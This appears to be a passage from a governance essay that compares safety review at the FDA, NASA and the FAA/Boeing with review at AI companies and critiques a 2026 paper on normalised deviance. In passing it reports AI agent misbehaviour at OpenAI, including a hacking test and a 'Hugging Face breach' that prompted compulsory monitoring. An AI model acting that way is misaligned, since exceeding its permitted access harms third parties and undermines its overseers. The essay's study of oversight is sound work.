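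There is therefore strong evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs, but much weaker evidence that they made those approvals less safe. Faster reviews also brought patients useful drugs sooner, so the deadlines could have done more good than harm even if Carpenter was right.

Carpenter and colleagues' explanation for the hurry applies well beyond medicine. When an agency misses a deadline, everyone can see it at once and the loss of money is certain, whereas the harm from a bad decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the last stages of review suffer most, such as deciding what warnings to put on the label. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group was at a similar stage when it had to interpret the GPT-4o results at the end of a short week.

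### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a faulty sensor gave it incorrect readings.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the history of Boeing's MCAS from earlier investigations. After Airbus announced a more efficient rival, Boeing modified its existing 737 because a new design would have taken longer and cost more. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the result as a variant of the 737, airlines could avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots. Boeing added MCAS because larger engines changed how the aircraft handled.

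MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing then gave it more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. OpenAI made a similar mistake in 2025, when it tested several changes to GPT-4o separately and found each one harmless.

The FAA was responsible for certifying the aircraft, but Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis as the FAA's authorised representatives. A regulator would need a very large staff to repeat the manufacturer's work, and delegating the analysis had produced generally good results for decades. According to Barkett and colleagues, this record contributed to the problem because the FAA's trust in Boeing came to replace independent checks.

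A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had also overruled their own engineers' concerns about the certification. Working for the government evidently did not give the engineers enough influence to change the result.

The FAA stood to lose little if certification took another year, but Boeing could lose orders to Airbus. By letting Boeing's employees do the analysis, the agency moved part of the review to the organisation with the most to lose from a delay. AI companies have even more control over their own review, because they usually write the standard as well as check whether they have met it.

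### Where agencies and companies differ

The comparison below covers typical arrangements, and the three agencies did not always fit them.

| | Government agency | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for a delay | Mostly the applicant and the people waiting for the product | The company, through lost sales and ground lost to rivals |
| Who is to blame for harm | Named officials, often at public hearings | The company, often after a leak, a lawsuit or its own disclosure |
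| Who can change the rule | Legislators, or the agency after public notice and comment | The company, sometimes with effect on the same day |
| Is the record public? | Much of it, especially after an inquiry | What the company publishes or the law requires |
| What managers can do to reviewers | Overrule them, but not easily dismiss them | Overrule or dismiss them |
| What follows a serious failure | An outside inquiry and often a long halt | Usually the company's own review and a short pause |

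Unlike most agencies that review safety, NASA also operated what it reviewed, so a late launch disrupted its own flight schedule, much as a late model disrupts a developer's plans.

Agencies can also change some internal rules easily. A regulation that binds other people usually takes months or years to amend, but NASA's reporting duties were internal, and changing them in 1983 took little more than a proposal and a signature on behalf of the programme manager. Anthropic's safety framework is closer to those internal procedures than to a regulation, which helps explain how the company could relax its security standard eight days before launching Claude Opus 4.

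Agencies and companies differ more in their public records. The commission questioned named managers at Thiokol and NASA about a single evening and published their conflicting answers. OpenAI has never explained why its on-call staff let a hacking test continue on 27 June 2026, and the executives who rejected calls for more monitoring remain unidentified. Carpenter put the raw data from his drug study online, and he and the FDA could argue about individual drugs. Nobody could do the same study of AI models, because developers rarely disclose when testing began and ended.

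The prospect of public blame may also discourage people from reporting their mistakes. Barkett and colleagues recommend copying American aviation's anonymous reporting system, which does not assign fault. That system operates alongside separate accident investigations, so one need not replace the other.

Protection from dismissal gives safety reviewers less influence than one might expect. NASA kept its safety staff out of the Challenger decision without dismissing them. Their offices had few people and ranked low in the hierarchy, and nobody invited them to the meeting about the launch. An AI company could exclude reviewers with secure jobs in the same way.

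The halts after the accidents were long. Shuttle flights did not resume until September 1988, and the 737 MAX stayed out of service in the United States for about 20 months. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026 and decided for itself when to resume. The comparison is a little unfair, because the accidents killed people, while OpenAI's agent had apparently damaged nothing. A long halt also does not guarantee a lasting repair. NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after its managers had grown used to seeing foam break off the fuel tank during launches.

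### Whether agencies slow down and firms speed up

Two well-known books on American government give reasons to expect agencies to be slower and more cautious than firms. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that government managers focus more on their constraints than on their tasks. They cannot keep the money they save, they do not choose their own goals, and they answer to many overseers. An official therefore gains little by finishing early but may get into serious trouble by breaking a rule.

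In *Red Tape* (1977), Herbert Kaufman explained why the rules accumulate. Most of them exist because somebody demanded protection, often after a scandal, and the people they protect resist their removal. Together, the two books support a common view that agencies keep adding layers of approval and slowing down.

The same reasoning predicts the opposite for companies. A firm keeps what it earns by launching early, so it would tend to shorten its reviews, exempt products from them, or relabel products to avoid them. Many of the AI cases from 2022 to 2025 fit this prediction, including the short testing of GPT-4o and the "experimental" label on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

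The FDA before 1992 fits the account of agencies fairly well. Approving a dangerous drug could cause a scandal, but few people noticed when a useful drug arrived a year late. NASA fits it less well because, although it had layers of review, it was also hurrying. William Rogers, who chaired the Challenger commission, complained of a process that served to "eliminate the elements of judgment and good sense", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. The number of signatures stayed high while fewer people examined the hardware, so an outsider who counted the steps would have thought NASA cautious.

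Meta does not fit neatly with the prediction about companies. It built a large review process under a government order and later automated much of the work. It was a private-sector company throughout, so ownership cannot explain why the process grew and then changed.

How much an organization loses by delaying seems to explain more than whether it is a government agency or a company. The FDA provides the best evidence, because it was a government agency both before and after 1992. Once it could lose fees by being late, its approvals bunched before the deadline and shifted when the deadline changed. NASA had a demanding flight schedule, and Boeing employees did much of the analysis on the 737 MAX, where Boeing would pay for a delay. OpenAI was a business in both 2024 and 2026, but it behaved differently. After the Hugging Face breach, it probably stood to lose more by releasing a badly behaved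 model than by holding it back.

NASA's Apollo programme is a serious objection, because it suggests that an organisation in a hurry can maintain strong checks if it has the money and gives its safety staff real standing. President Kennedy had promised a Moon landing before the end of the 1960s, and a delay would have been humiliating. Yet the commission described exacting procedures during Apollo and a large safety organisation with overlapping checks. Even so, a fire during a test killed three astronauts in 1967.

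Ownership matters more for what outsiders can discover and correct. A president could appoint a commission to examine NASA's decisions, and Congress could investigate the FAA, but the outside investigators at OpenAI had to accept the company's limits on what they examined. Lawmakers could give investigators similar power over AI developers even if the companies remain private.

This comparison also makes the agencies look worse than a random sample of reviews would. People study Challenger and the 737 MAX because they ended in disaster, while an agency that refused an unsafe launch would leave much less documentation.

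### The 2026 paper on normalised deviance

Barkett and colleagues face the same selection problem but draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that AI developers may be "structurally predisposed to drift toward failure", even when staff are competent and follow every procedure. They base this on Challenger, the 737 MAX and the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. At Three Mile Island, operators had become used to handling small faults informally. When a valve stuck open, they misjudged the state of the reactor because their instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings.

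The paper draws on these cases and earlier research to describe four mechanisms that lead organisations to accept growing risks. They are production pressure, structural secrecy, false assurance (past success makes a risky practice look safe), and the weakening of independent oversight as regulators and companies grow closer.

They find all four in AI development. Developers compete fiercely, treat trouble-free releases as evidence of safety, separate safety teams from the people who decide on launches, and mostly check their own work.

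Much of this fits the cases from AI companies. OpenAI's executives put release dates ahead of extra monitoring, and word of agent misbehavior seen in May 2026 did not reach the responsible leaders. The evidence for false assurance is weaker. Barkett and colleagues cite the Hugging Face breach as an example of it, but OpenAI has not said that it kept going because earlier tests were trouble-free, and by July its staff had already seen trouble several times.

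Their claim that oversight has eroded is also doubtful. The FAA had authority over Boeing and gave up part of it, but most AI developers have never had a regulator that could refuse a launch. Barkett and colleagues themselves describe AI governance as embryonic, so the problem is better described as missing oversight. The remedy would then be a law and a budget to create an agency, rather than new habits at an agency that has grown too trusting.

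They also argue that AI is more dangerous organisationally because it combines mechanisms that "appeared singly in the historical cases". The evidence on Challenger contradicts this, because NASA had all four mechanisms in 1986. It had a pressing schedule, took comfort from 24 earlier flights, failed to pass warnings upward and had safety offices that reported to the people they checked.

The greatest weakness is the choice of cases. Barkett and colleagues picked disasters with unusually full records and included no similar organisation that avoided one. Suppose 80 of 100 organisations working with dangerous technology show all four mechanisms, and three of the 100 have a disaster. Even if the mechanisms had no effect, there would be about a 50% chance that all three were among the 80. An investigator who studied only those three would then find all four mechanisms in every case and could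 easily conclude that they caused the disasters.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they end in failure, and write that "consistency is not proof". They accept that staff departures and repeated revisions of safety policies could equally come from organisations that are learning. They also note that AI developers think about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did, and that an AI model's faults are harder to measure than damage to an O-ring. These limits weaken their claim that AI developers are predisposed to fail, though their evidence does support a warning that such failures are possible.

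Other studies of past failures have the same limitation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1* sorts eleven cases from other industries into failures of leadership, procedure and performance. These categories help investigators describe what went wrong, but without successful cases for comparison, investigators can't tell which weaknesses matter most.

Barkett and colleagues propose a test that could distinguish learning from normalisation. If developers are learning, they would revise their safety policies after new safety information. If they are accepting more risk, the revisions would follow competitive events and make the policies more permissive. Anthropic's decision to make its promised pause depend on its rivals looks like normalisation, while OpenAI's compulsory monitoring after the Hugging Face breach looks like learning.

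Revisions made just before a launch, as some of Anthropic's have been, would be hard to classify. The test would be more useful if researchers recorded when each change was first proposed and what reason its supporters gave at the time. They should also include models whose release was delayed or stopped by a review, such as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, to supply some of the missing comparison.

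Their recommendations are more convincing than their prediction. They want developers to move to the next stage of a release only with positive evidence of safety, and to give the power to halt the release to someone who is not responsible for shipping it. Lund's testimony supports the first recommendation well, since it shows how easily the burden of proof can shift without anyone deciding that it should.

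FDA reviewers did not work for the drug companies, but they still rushed to meet deadlines because their agency's income depended partly on speed. Barkett and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators of AI get their funding from sources other than the companies they evaluate. That would remove the companies' financial influence, but evaluators could still rush if a government grant set a strict timetable. They would also need funding that they keep when a review runs late.
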